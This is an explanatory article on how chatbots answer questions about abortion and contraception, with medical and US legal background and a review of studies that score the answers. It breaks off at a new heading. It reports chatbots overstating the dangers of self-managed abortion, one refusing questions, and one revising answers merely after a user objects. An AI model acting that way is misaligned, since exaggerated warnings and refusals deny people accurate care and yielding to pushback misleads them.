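# Chatbots as a source of reproductive health information, and how they should state the limits on abortion access in each jurisdiction

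## Abortion and contraception care, and how a chatbot answers questions about it

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions they would once have typed into a search engine or taken to a doctor, including questions about abortion and contraception. The medical part of a good answer is much the same everywhere, but the legal part depends on the jurisdiction, such as a country or US state, and can change within weeks. For example, an answer about abortion law that was correct in Houston in 2020 is wrong there now, and an answer that is correct in Seattle today may also be wrong in Houston.

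### The medical background

A medication abortion ends a pregnancy with medicines, usually mifepristone followed by misoprostol. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, the hormone that maintains the lining of the uterus and so sustains the pregnancy. Misoprostol softens the cervix, the neck of the uterus, and makes the uterus contract and expel the pregnancy, with cramps and bleeding much like those of a miscarriage. Most of this can happen at home because it doesn't require an operating room. In a telehealth abortion, a clinician prescribes the pills remotely and they usually arrive by post. In a self-managed abortion, a person ends the pregnancy without a clinician's direct supervision, often with the same two medicines.

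In a procedural abortion, a clinician empties the uterus through the cervix, using suction in early pregnancy and suction with instruments later. Many older texts call this "surgical" abortion, although it involves no incision.

Clinicians count the weeks of pregnancy from the first day of the last menstrual period, because most women know that date but not exactly when they conceived. Conception usually happens about two weeks later, so a woman who is "six weeks pregnant" conceived about four weeks ago. If she has a regular four-week cycle, her period is two weeks late. A gestational limit is the point in pregnancy after which a law forbids most abortions. A six-week limit therefore leaves her about two weeks from the missed period to take a test, decide and get an appointment. Some laws count differently. Germany's twelve-week limit runs from conception, which makes it about fourteen weeks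 by the usual count, so a chatbot's answer can be two weeks off if it leaves out the starting point.

Contraception prevents a pregnancy from beginning. The pill, patch, vaginal ring, injection and implant all release hormones, which mostly work by stopping ovulation (the release of an egg) or by thickening the mucus that sperm must cross. An intrauterine device (IUD) sits in the uterus and releases either a hormone or copper, which is toxic to sperm. Condoms and diaphragms block sperm. Fertility awareness means tracking the menstrual cycle and avoiding unprotected sex on fertile days. Sterilisation is a permanent method.

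Emergency contraception is a pill or device used after sex. The pills contain levonorgestrel or ulipristal acetate and work mainly by delaying ovulation, so that sperm die before an egg is released. A copper IUD, if a clinician fits it within days of sex, prevents fertilisation and may also stop a fertilised egg from implanting in the uterus. None of these ends an established pregnancy, whereas mifepristone and misoprostol do. People often confuse the "morning-after pill" with the "abortion pill", but some of the dispute over whether emergency contraception can cause an abortion is about definitions. Medical bodies generally date pregnancy from implantation. Many opponents of abortion date it from fertilisation, and by that definition preventing a fertilised egg from implanting would also be an abortion.

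### Why US abortion law differs by state

The US Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade* established a federal constitutional right to abortion up to viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the uterus. The Court overturned *Roe* on June 24, 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about a Mississippi law against abortion after 15 weeks. The ruling left abortion law to the states. Many enacted "trigger bans", as Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* recounts, while others kept abortion legal or strengthened its protection. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a list of states to recruit people for interviews, on which 22 states allowed abortion until viability or with no limit at the time of the study and 12 banned it fully.

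### How a chatbot forms an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what text comes next. Given a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. This procedure does not require looking up a statute or a medical guideline, but the model can still produce a correct statement of the law because correct statements were common in its training text.

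Developers stop collecting a model's training text some time before they release the model, and people go on using it long afterwards. A model whose text ended in the spring of 2022 would describe *Roe* as current law. Answers about a single state also go out of date whenever a court suspends that state's ban or lets it take effect again. This is a problem of currency, meaning whether an answer matches the facts and the law on the day the user reads it.

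Text from before the end date can also be inconsistent. Kaleva and colleagues put Missouri among the states where abortion was legal at least until viability, while Salon describes access there as highly restricted, with limited exceptions for medical emergencies. Missouri's voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution in November 2024, and over the following year court orders halted and restored care more than once, so a model may well learn from confident passages of both kinds. Amy Merrill, a co-founder of Plan C, which provides information on abortion pills, told Salon that some AI tools take a sentence like "abortion is banned in Texas" to mean that no abortion is available there. She considers this false because people in Texas still receive pills by post. Merrill is an advocate, and she gives no count of such errors. A journalist could also fairly reply that "ban" is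 the accurate word for what the Texas statute does. But the sentence describes the law, and a person who asks "can I get an abortion?" may be asking whether she can obtain care in practice.

Many chatbots can now search the web and compose their answers from some of the pages they find. This can correct outdated information from the model's training, but it also makes the answer depend on whoever wrote the pages. Hanse, in *AI & Abortion Care*, a post for Amnesty's feminist network in the UK, describes asking Google whether a person can change their mind after taking mifepristone. The AI-written summary above the results cited three sources. Two were anti-abortion pregnancy centres, which offer pregnancy support and seek to dissuade people from abortion. Critics call them "crisis pregnancy centers" and supporters often say "pregnancy resource centers". Hanse attributes these citations to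 a deliberate strategy of writing pages so that AI systems will cite and repeat them.

A single screenshot cannot show how common the pattern is. Abortion-rights groups also tailor their writing to AI systems. Rebecca Nall, who founded the abortion-finding site I Need an A, told Salon that her group has been changing its language for this purpose and encouraging others to do the same. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, now words the updates to its map of state laws with AI summaries in mind.

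A citation does little to protect readers if the cited page is unreliable. *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (Chernobylskaya, 2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, follows Veronika, a 26-year-old who wanted to know whether she might regret an abortion. She asked ChatGPT for recent German studies and got three sources. One was not a study and came from a network of abortion opponents. It took figures from a real German study, ELSA, out of context, and ChatGPT turned these into the claim that most women feel guilt and shame after an abortion. Veronika told the chatbot that it sounded as though no woman felt better afterwards.

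A chatbot's answer also depends on the user's words and circumstances, because the model responds to the whole conversation so far and some products add notes from earlier chats or an approximate location. If a user asks "Can I get an abortion at ten weeks?", a plain yes is a good start when the system has placed the user in Washington state, but in Texas the answer has to begin with the ban. Without any location, the model must ask, cover several cases or guess, and the user may not notice which it did. One of the women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed recalled a chatbot suggesting places in Texas that could not provide an abortion because state law forbids it.

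Context affects a chatbot's tone as well as the facts it gives. ChatGPT first congratulated Veronika on her pregnancy, which she already knew she did not want to continue, and only later explained the law and her next steps. Context also affects how a chatbot responds to objections. Six of the 18 interviewees trusted chatbots more because they could keep up a dialogue, respond to feedback and correct themselves. One said that when they told the chatbot something did not sound true, it apologized and revised its answer. This seems a weak reason for trust, since a chatbot that revises its answer after a justified objection may also do so after a mistaken one.

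Finally, the software usually picks each word at random, roughly in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can produce different answers on the same day. If a model states a gestational limit correctly in nine runs out of ten, anyone who tries it once will probably think it reliable. But if ten people ask independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong limit.

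Random variation also complicates testing. In a test described by Chernobylskaya, journalists put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in German, English and Italian between February and April 2026. They posed as a 16-year-old, a 28-year-old in the probation period of a job and a 36-year-old mother of two, and each persona asked seven questions in sequence. The first replies were all sympathetic and mostly correct in substance. But the 36 conversations included only one for each combination of persona, language and chatbot. That is enough to reveal an error that recurs across many conversations, but not enough to tell whether a difference between two chatbots would appear again if the test were repeated.

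### How many people ask, and why

About a third of American adults have used chatbots for health information. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in a poll from late February and early March that 32% had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% ever do so, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Regular use is less common but rising quickly. In a KFF (2026) poll of a new sample in May, 29% said they used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier West Health and Gallup poll, covered in PBS News' *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026), found that roughly a quarter had done so in the previous 30 days.

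Most people still use older sources of health information. In KFF's poll from the start of the year, 80% had sought health information from a professional and 68% from a search engine. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results, so some people get a chatbot-like answer without choosing one. Chatbot use is highest in the age groups most likely to need contraception or abortion care, at 44% of adults under 30 and 40% of those aged 30 to 49, compared with 17% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center.

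*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Wintergerst, 2026) presents an April survey in Germany by the digital industry association Bitkom. Of the people who use AI, 34% ask it for advice on health and 44% on personal questions. Since 579 of the 1,003 respondents used AI, the health figure amounts to about a fifth of everyone aged 16 or over. Bitkom's *Dr. KI* (2025), from five months earlier, reports that 45% of Germans ask chatbots about symptoms and health topics. Use is unlikely to have halved in that time, so the two surveys probably asked different things, and it would be unwise to rely on either number alone.

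None of these surveys counts questions about abortion or contraception. Salon reports a lack of published data on how many people use AI for abortion information, although abortion-rights groups are seeing more visitors arrive from chatbots. The most detailed study of such users is by Kaleva and colleagues, who interviewed 18 Americans aged 22 to 45, half of them in states with abortion bans. Four had asked about abortion, two of them about the law, one about access to clinics and one about care at home. Others had asked about emergency contraception, side effects of birth control, menstrual problems or the approach of menopause. The researchers chose people who already used chatbots for reproductive health, so the interviews can explain motives but can't be used to estimate how common the habit is.

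Speed is the reason people most often give for using AI for health information. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who had done so called quick or immediate information a major reason. All 18 interviewees mentioned ease and convenience, and one in West Virginia said, "I don't have to schedule an appointment and wait for that information."

Users cite cost and access less often overall, but young users cite them much more often. About one in five users told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and a similar share cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited this lack of access.

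Shame is harder to measure because answers depend on how the pollster words the question. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* reports that 18% of recent users were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Pew asked about a milder feeling and found that 18% of all adults, or just over half of its chatbot health users, use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Abortion carries more stigma than most health topics, so general surveys may well understate how often shame leads people to ask a chatbot about it. Hanse suggests that using a chatbot feels easier than phoning a clinic because people don't have to worry about how a receptionist will react.

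In KFF's poll, 36% of users said a major reason for using AI tools was that they were more comfortable looking things up privately. Yet 77% of the public, with similar majorities among users, worried about the privacy of medical information they give to these tools. These findings are compatible if people want to keep the matter from family, neighbours and clinic staff, regardless of what the company stores. Most interviewees were willing to give personal details to get a useful answer, but many made an exception for abortion, especially in states with bans.

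Five of the 18 interviewees also valued chatbots because they considered them less influenced by politics, morals or religion than social media, doctors or friends, while six feared biased answers. Seventeen thought the information they received was accurate and up to date. Ten had used it to make health decisions, including how to manage symptoms during an abortion at home, and four had not tried to check it.

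## What "reliable" means, and how medical answers score

People who call a chatbot reliable may have any of four properties in mind. An answer is accurate if what it states is true, and complete if it contains what the reader needs to act on it safely. It is current if it still holds on the day the reader gets it. A chatbot is consistent if people in the same situation who ask the same question get the same substance each time. An answer about medication abortion can have one of these properties and lack another:

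| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Completeness | "Take mifepristone, then misoprostol a day or two later, and expect cramps and bleeding." This is true, but the reader does not learn how much bleeding is an emergency. |
| Completeness | Accuracy | The answer covers doses, side effects, warning signs and follow-up, but recommends a home pregnancy test after a few days. The pregnancy hormone stays in the body for weeks, so the test can be positive even though the abortion worked. |
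| Currency | Consistency | The answer gives the ways of taking misoprostol that guidelines now recommend: in the vagina, under the tongue or inside the cheek. The next day the same question produces advice to swallow the tablets. |
| Consistency | Currency | The chatbot always gives seven weeks as the limit on the US label for mifepristone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised that limit to ten weeks in 2016. |

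It helps to judge currency separately from accuracy because outdated answers, though also wrong, have different causes from other errors. The FDA's original 2000 label for mifepristone, now outdated, directed patients to swallow the misoprostol. A model can learn that instruction from pages that were correct when written, and a grader using an old leaflet will mark it as correct. Newer training text or a web search may fix this kind of error, but neither helps much with a mistake that respectable websites still repeat.

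### The first tests of abortion answers

Mediboina, Badam and Chodavarapu (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Information on Medication Abortion*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini) 14 questions on October 7, 2023. The questions and the answer key both came from the websites of two organisations that support abortion care, the National Abortion Federation and the Reproductive Health Access Project. Where a chatbot's answer differed from the key, the researchers consulted the guidelines of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), the field's main professional body in the US. Two of them independently graded each answer from 1 to 6 for accuracy and from 1 to 3 for completeness. All three then discussed any differences until they agreed.

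ChatGPT averaged about 5.3 for accuracy, where 5 means "nearly all correct", and Bard averaged 4.5. But Bard declined two questions no matter how the researchers phrased them, and each refusal counted as zero. On the 12 questions it did answer, it averaged 5.25, about the same as ChatGPT.

The scores also suggest that a more complete answer is not always more correct. Only two of ChatGPT's eight answers with top marks for completeness were fully correct, compared with four of the six rated adequate for completeness. With 14 questions this could easily be chance, but longer answers do leave more room for mistakes.

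The average scores don't show which mistakes the chatbots made. Both described swallowing misoprostol, which works less well than the recommended routes. Both also suggested a home pregnancy test within about a week, although the researchers' sources advise waiting at least four weeks, and mentioned tampons for tracking bleeding, although the sources recommend pads. ChatGPT called fever after a medication abortion abnormal, but a mild fever is common after each dose, and only one that lasts more than 24 hours suggests an infection. Bard warned that women who had had several abortions may be at higher risk of an incomplete one, which the researchers considered misleading.

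Some of these errors overstate danger, including the claims about fever and repeated abortions. The early pregnancy test does too, because a false positive can convince a woman that the abortion failed. Other errors understate danger. A woman who swallows the misoprostol is more likely than she expects to remain pregnant, and one who uses tampons may not notice that she is bleeding too heavily. Mediboina and colleagues called the inaccuracies minor, and most of them are, but their scale measures how much of an answer is wrong without accounting for how much harm the error could do.

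In *Automating untruths*, McMahon and McMahon (2024) found mainly that ChatGPT overstated danger. They asked it, when it ran on the language model GPT-3.5, 65 basic questions about abortion pills and self-managed abortion, followed up on unclear answers, and sorted the resulting 11,000 words by theme. They didn't score the answers, so their work can't provide an error rate. ChatGPT correctly described how to use mifepristone with misoprostol, how to use misoprostol alone, and which side effects to expect. Its one mistake about using the pills was again to suggest that people usually swallow misoprostol or insert it into the vagina.

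ChatGPT called self-managed abortion dangerous and "not recommended", and claimed that going without a clinician increases the risk of complications. It also said that if the medicine fails "an ectopic pregnancy may result". Abortion pills cannot cause an ectopic pregnancy, which is one that implants outside the uterus. McMahon and McMahon contrast these answers with research in which self-managed abortion with both medicines was about 96% effective and fewer than 1% of people had a serious adverse event. Outdated training data does not explain the errors, because the World Health Organization had published a protocol for self-management in 2020 and the model's training text ran into 2021.

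Part of their case is open to dispute because much of the research on self-managed abortion follows people who got their pills from an online service or had help from trained volunteers. It is weaker evidence about people who buy pills from an unknown website and take them alone. An undetected ectopic pregnancy is dangerous and the pills do not treat it, so a complete answer should describe its symptoms. ChatGPT went well beyond that when it presented the pills as a possible cause of ectopic pregnancy.

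The harm from such exaggeration depends on where the reader lives. A woman in Seattle who reads that she should see a clinician first can do so, but no clinic in Houston can lawfully give her an ordinary abortion. McMahon and McMahon warn that unfounded fear of the pills may push people towards poisons or physical injury, or make them feel they have to continue the pregnancy. They did not study users, so it is unclear how often a chatbot's answer has this effect.

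The harshest ratings come from *Reproductive health and ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Xu, Lotke and colleagues. Hanse reports that healthcare providers rated 65% of ChatGPT 3.5's answers to common abortion questions acceptable but only 8% complete. Mediboina and colleagues had rated all of the same model's answers at least adequately complete, and 57% comprehensive. The two teams probably meant different things by "complete", since the model is unlikely to have done so much worse in one test than in the other.

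The threshold for a good answer matters just as much. *Artificial intelligence in obstetrics and gynecology*, a test of ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini, counted an answer as acceptable if it was at least "nearly all correct" and adequately complete. By that rule, the scores Mediboina and colleagues published give ChatGPT 12 acceptable answers out of 14 and Bard 10. If only top marks on both scales count, Bard leads with four to ChatGPT's two. A reader who sees "65% acceptable" without the rule can't tell whether the other 35% were dangerous or just incomplete.

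Popular accounts tend to leave out such details. Salon cited the 65% figure in August 2026, although OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT two years earlier. Hanse writes that ChatGPT was "actively spreading misinformation" about self-managed abortion but omits that McMahon and McMahon found its directions for using the pills mostly accurate.

### Contraception

Questions about a missed contraceptive pill are a good test of completeness, because the right advice depends on the type of pill, how many the woman has missed and where she is in the pack. In *Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health*, Burns, Bakaj and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 a sequence of 11 such questions in February 2024. A specialist in obstetrics and gynaecology found the answers vague, confusing and less accurate than Google's search results. ChatGPT gave no sources, even when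 asked. Its answers required a college reading level, while the snippets at the top of Google's results were suitable for a child of about eleven.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers asked ChatGPT all 11 questions but asked Google only the first. They also used four people's accounts. Answers to a 76-year-old with an elementary education, whose first language was not English, took an average of 17 seconds to read, while answers to the other three took 48 to 57 seconds. Burns and colleagues inferred that ChatGPT had access to some information about its users, but with only one run per account, the difference could be random variation. If the effect is real, a shorter answer may suit someone who finds English hard, as long as it keeps the warnings.

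Later tests are more favourable. Muluk (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Platforms*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 30 of ACOG's questions on birth control, including emergency contraception, and rated the answers of both as high quality. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, on fictitious cases, some involving women whose medical history ruled out contraceptives that contain oestrogen. All three identified the main reasons against these methods and recommended suitable alternatives.

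Yet contraception was the hardest of ten topics in *WHBench* (2026), a test of women's health answers that includes models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.8 on contraception and 80.5 on hormonal health, which includes hormone replacement therapy. GPT-5.4 had the highest contraception score of the listed models, at 57.9, and Mistral Large scored 36.5. Graders give credit for each point in a rubric, so a score of 55 does not mean that 45% of the answers were wrong.

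The results may be less contradictory than they look, because a written case supplies every fact the model needs and official eligibility tables determine which methods are safe, while a rubric can also penalise omissions. Real users are harder still to advise, because a woman who asks whether she can take the pill may not know that her migraines matter. A chatbot that would pass every written case could still give her unsafe advice if it doesn't ask about them.

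### A 60% failure rate that is not an everyday error rate

The most alarming recent figure comes from *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models failed about 60% of the questions in its benchmark, a fixed set used to compare models. Seventeen clinicians, pharmacists and researchers wrote 345 questions on women's health, and each question went to one of 13 models at random. The researchers set aside the 249 questions (72%) whose answers were judged correct. The other 96 became the benchmark, which all 13 models then answered in full.

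Gruber and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already failed, so a high failure rate on them doesn't show how often models usually fail. The first-round failure rate of 28% is a better estimate, but only for questions like these, which were often harder than what most people ask. In one, a doctor asks which drug to give a patient with acute heart failure, and the only clue that she is pregnant is a mention of two heart tones.

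Even the 28% failure rate depends on judgement. The experts submitted 143 answers as failures, and internal reviewers accepted 96 of them as such. The reviewers dropped duplicates, questions that were not specific to women, and errors they considered unproven or unimportant. If all 143 came from the original 345 questions, the other 47 were counted as correct, and the experts themselves rejected 41% of the answers.

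In the final benchmark, a single evaluator failed an answer only if it repeated the exact error that the expert had identified, so answers that passed may contain other mistakes. GPT-5 failed 47% of the questions, the lowest rate, and Ministral-8B, a small model, failed 73%. Models failed 69% of the time on questions that had exposed outdated guidance and 50% of the time on those that had exposed missing information. The failure rate for obstetrics and gynaecology was 57%, with no separate result for abortion or contraception.

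The 60% figure is useful for deciding how to check an answer. When one model makes a mistake, another will often make the same one, probably because both have learned from much the same text. Asking Gemini the same question is therefore a weaker check on ChatGPT's answer than a user may think. A clinic's leaflet or a pharmacist would be a more independent check.

### Nepali, and differences between languages

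Most tests of health answers are in English. A large exception is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries in Nepali* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2023 and February 2024, field workers across Nepal helped 9,035 people ask GPT-3.5 their own questions. One version of the chatbot used the model alone, and another first retrieved passages from Nepali health booklets and training manuals. Four specialists then labelled the answers to 14,132 questions. About 8% of the conversation was about contraceptives and 5% about abortion.

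The specialists judged 62.1% of the answers accurate and 13.8% inaccurate. Only 35.1% met every criterion, meaning they were also complete, relevant, up to date, not too long, in the language of the question and free of safety problems. Just 0.2% gave advice that did not fit Nepal, such as a contraceptive not sold there, and 0.5% gave outdated advice.

Part of the gap between 62.1% and 35.1% arose because the researchers capped the length of the answers, which cut off 65% of them mid-sentence. The paper's figures also conflict, because another passage states that 74% of all answers were inadequate, which would leave at most 26% that met every criterion. The study is good evidence that many accurate answers fell short in other ways, but it doesn't establish exactly how many.

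The answers also didn't always match the language of the question. About 84% of the questions were in Nepali but only 74% of the answers were, so roughly one question in ten was asked in Nepali and answered in English. Another 7.5% of the answers mixed languages, sometimes including Hindi. Most users typed Nepali in Latin letters, as people often do on phones, rather than in Devanagari, its usual script.

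The researchers later put 100 of the questions to GPT-4, which answered 50 accurately, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were replies in Latin letters to questions in Latin letters. It did better when it replied to such questions in Devanagari, perhaps because its training text contained more Nepali in that script. The 100 questions seem to have been unusually difficult, since GPT-3.5's overall accuracy was 62%, so the size of the improvement may be different on ordinary questions.

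Sharma, Khadka and colleagues did not ask the model the same questions in English, so their results cannot show how much worse Nepali speakers fare than English speakers. The journalists whose test Chernobylskaya describes used three languages but held too few conversations to compare the languages. A proper comparison would need the same questions asked many times in each language, and graders who apply one standard to all the answers.

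### How far the scores can be trusted

Small tests miss rare errors. The specialists in Nepal found that 98 answers, fewer than 1%, could lead to unsafe actions. A test with 14 questions would miss a problem that rare about nine times out of ten. Even if 30 answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. Tests of this size cannot distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 5%, a difference that matters a great deal for a chatbot that answers millions of health questions.

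Few tests measure consistency. McMahon and McMahon decided not to repeat their questions because GPT-3.5 could not look up new information. That is a reasonable basis for not expecting updated answers, but answers can also vary at random. Antelo, Brustman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence Platform Answering Common Pregnancy Questions*, asked ChatGPT each of 28 questions about pregnancy complications three times, and described the results in their subtitle as "Satisfactory but Inconsistent". Riley, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Fidelity of AI-Generated Information on Long-Acting Reversible Contraceptive Methods*, also varied the wording. They asked ChatGPT eight questions on three days, using both general names such as "hormonal implant" and brand names such as Nexplanon.

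Graders also disagree, and some studies don't report by how much. Mediboina and colleagues settled their differences by discussion and published only the final scores. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues had two specialists label the same 100 answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.76 when the specialists could choose "partially accurate" and 0.87, on a different sample, when they had to choose between accurate and inaccurate. Much of the disagreement probably involves the middle category, where many chatbot answers belong.

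The standard used to judge chatbot answers can also be flawed. In *The OB-GYN Take on GPT*, Burleson, Boardley and colleagues (2026) had five specialists grade answers to ten patient questions, without knowing whether each answer came from one of three chatbots or from ACOG's patient leaflets. The questions included how soon to use emergency contraception and whether abortion is safe. The leaflets averaged 4.06 out of 5 for accuracy, below ChatGPT (4.42), Gemini (4.40) and Microsoft's Copilot (4.52), although only the difference from Copilot was statistically significant.

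ACOG's leaflets probably did not contain more errors than chatbots did in 2023. The leaflets also scored lowest for being specific, so the graders may have marked down short answers as less accurate. When the specialists chose which answer they would use with a patient, they picked ACOG's and ChatGPT's most often, 14 times each, and Copilot's least often. These results are a problem for researchers who use ACOG's material as the standard of truth, as several have. If the standard scores about 4 out of 5, a chatbot that scores 4.4 has not necessarily made mistakes.

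An opponent of abortion could raise a different objection, that the answer keys come from organisations that support it. This hardly matters for many questions, such as how long the pregnancy hormone stays in the blood, but it matters more for "Is abortion safe?" Medical bodies answer that question by the risk to the woman, which they consider low. Opponents often dispute the complication figures, and they also count the death of the fetus as a harm. A chatbot can avoid part of this dispute by saying that it means medical risk to the woman and giving the figures.

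In some fields, the correct answer varies by country. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested eight models against Chinese rules on assisted reproduction. Depending on the model, between 4% and 30% of answers to open questions contradicted the rules, contained factual errors or gave unsafe guidance. Some of those answers might be acceptable under another country's rules, so the test measures both knowledge and compliance with Chinese rules.

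All these results are harder to apply today because the models tested are old. Burleson and colleagues published in January 2026 but collected their answers in April 2023. The studies by Mediboina, McMahon, Xu, Lotke and their colleagues all used ChatGPT 3.5. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in Nepal and the results of Gruber and colleagues both suggest that newer models generally do better. Search-enabled models can also look up current guidelines.

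Outdated instructions about misoprostol are therefore probably less common now. Exaggerated warnings about self-managed abortion may persist, because GPT-3.5 produced them even though better evidence was already available. *WHBench* cannot settle this because it has no separate abortion topic. Search also creates problems. When Campaign for Accountability (2025), a US watchdog group, asked five AI products about "abortion pill reversal", an unproven treatment, all five directed users to an anti-abortion helpline at least once.

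Graders usually mark each answer separately, so they can miss an assumption that runs through a whole conversation. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues looked for such assumptions about abortion stigma. They had five models, including GPT-5.4, fill in an established 20-item questionnaire on behalf of 627 invented people whose age, race, education, religion and reproductive history matched the make-up of an earlier sample of US clinic patients. The questionnaire measures how harshly people judge themselves after an abortion, how much they worry about others' judgement, how isolated they feel and how far they think their community condemns abortion.

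Most of the models scored worry about others' judgement highest of the four, although it was the lowest among the real patients. Four of the five models gave Black women higher scores for this worry than white women, whereas white women scored higher in the patient sample. In the models' answers, women of all backgrounds also tended to tell almost nobody about their abortions.

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues had the models fill in questionnaires for invented people, and they make no claim about how the models treat real users. But the pattern would be hard to spot in an ordinary accuracy test, because a chatbot could give a woman correct medical facts in every reply and still leave her with the impression that her friends will condemn her. Secrecy can be sensible for someone with a violent partner or a hostile employer, and the five reproductive health experts who reviewed the results did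 not conclude that chatbots should encourage openness instead. The researchers recommend that a chatbot ask about safety, legal risk and trusted support before it assumes anything about who a user can tell.

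## Mistaken beliefs that users bring to their questions

A chatbot that answers every question exactly as asked will mislead some users, because some questions rest on mistaken beliefs. Suppose a woman who is six weeks pregnant writes, "Will one morning-after pill be enough, or do I need two?" Her question assumes, without saying so, that the pill can end a pregnancy. A mistaken belief of this kind is called a false presupposition. Whether the chatbot replies "one" or "two", she will still believe that the pill works, and she may lose a week finding out that it doesn't.

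Ignorance is easier to deal with than a mistaken belief. If a user asks "Can the morning-after pill end a pregnancy?", any accurate answer gives her the fact she lacks. But when a question assumes something false, the chatbot has to notice a claim that the user did not ask about.

Some beliefs that look like factual errors are moral views, which medical facts can't refute. A woman who asks how to forgive herself for killing her baby holds one such view of the fetus, and a woman who asks how to defend her right to choose holds another. A chatbot can help both women without disputing their views. The truth of other beliefs, such as "I still have time to book at a clinic here", depends on the jurisdiction.

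### "You can just get the pills online"

Many people in the US get abortion pills online, but the belief that this is easy combines at least six claims: websites offer the pills, the seller is genuine, a clinician will prescribe to the buyer's address, the pills will arrive in time, the buyer can afford them, and ordering them carries no legal risk. Whether each claim is true can vary from woman to woman.

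Websites offer pills to people in every US state, so that claim holds for nearly anyone there with internet access, but few women know this. KFF's *Abortion Experiences, Knowledge, and Attitudes Among Women in the U.S.*, based on a 2024 survey of 3,901 women aged 18 to 49, reports that 19% said people in their state could get the pills online and 10% said they could not. The other 71% were unsure or had never heard of medication abortion. A chatbot's users will therefore probably include more who don't know about online pills than who think the pills are easy to get.

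Licensed clinicians run some of the services that sell abortion pills online, while other websites sell the pills without a prescription. Chloe Murtagh and colleagues ordered from the second kind for a study published in 2018. The mifepristone tablets contained close to the labelled dose, but the weakest misoprostol tablets contained less than a fifth of theirs. A woman can be fairly confident of what she is getting if she uses a service that someone has vetted, but not if she clicks on an advertisement.

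Some clinicians will prescribe abortion pills to patients at most US addresses. *Abortion Rates Continue to Climb as Telehealth Reshapes Post-Dobbs America* (Ms. Magazine, 2026), an article that supports abortion rights, lists seven providers that send pills to restrictive states from states with shield laws, which protect local clinicians from other states' penalties. But the pills do not suit every patient. In *Accuracy of survey-based assessment of eligibility for medication abortion* (Ralph, 2025), clinicians judged 22% of 1,386 patients at nine abortion facilities ineligible, using an upper limit of 11 weeks of pregnancy. Some of these patients had come for a procedure, so the ineligible share may be lower among people who look for pills online.

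The same study shows how a chatbot could discourage eligible patients. Before an ultrasound, the patients answered questions about their health and how far along they were. Only 24 ineligible patients looked eligible from their answers, but 672 of the roughly 1,080 patients whom clinicians found eligible looked ineligible, often because they reported unexplained pain. A chatbot that applied the same checklist would wrongly turn away more than two women for each one it correctly warned.

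Plan C, which compiled the list and advocates for these services, says the seven providers deliver in a week or less. A woman who orders at six weeks of pregnancy would then receive the pills before ten weeks, the limit on the US label, but one who orders at nine and a half weeks may not. Some clinicians prescribe the pills after ten weeks. Plan C's figure doesn't cover sellers that ship from abroad, whose deliveries can take several weeks.

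The seven providers charge $150 or less. By comparison, Fierce Healthcare's *Nearly half of reproductive age women with Medicaid coverage* gives a median cost of $563 for a medication abortion. The article also reports that nearly half of the women of reproductive age on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, live in states that restrict its coverage of abortion. Many women who could not pay for a clinic can afford online pills. Women who don't have $150, or whose partners read their bank statements, still can't get them.

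Legal exposure varies most from person to person. An adult who orders for herself from a clinician in her own state, where telehealth abortion is legal, has very little legal risk. In states with bans, officials have mainly pursued the people who supply the pills. Fortiér (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor* that such states are targeting California doctors who prescribe across state lines. If/When/How, a legal organisation that supports abortion rights, points out in a guide to AI and abortion information that the patient's risk can depend on her immigration status, relationships and where she lives. A friend or parent who orders for her may be more exposed than she is.

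Opponents of telehealth abortion also object that the person who orders the pills may not be the one who takes them. Associated Press' *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned* (2026) reports that Rosalie Markezich, who joined Louisiana in a lawsuit over the prescribing rules for mifepristone, says she was coerced into taking abortion pills. A clinician who never meets the patient has fewer chances to notice coercion. Some women, by contrast, told KFF that a partner's relatives or their own family had pushed them into continuing a pregnancy. If a man asks where to order pills for his girlfriend, a chatbot can't tell whether he is helping her or forcing her, but it can say that the decision is hers and that she should speak to the clinician herself.

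### "No one in a state with a ban can get pills"

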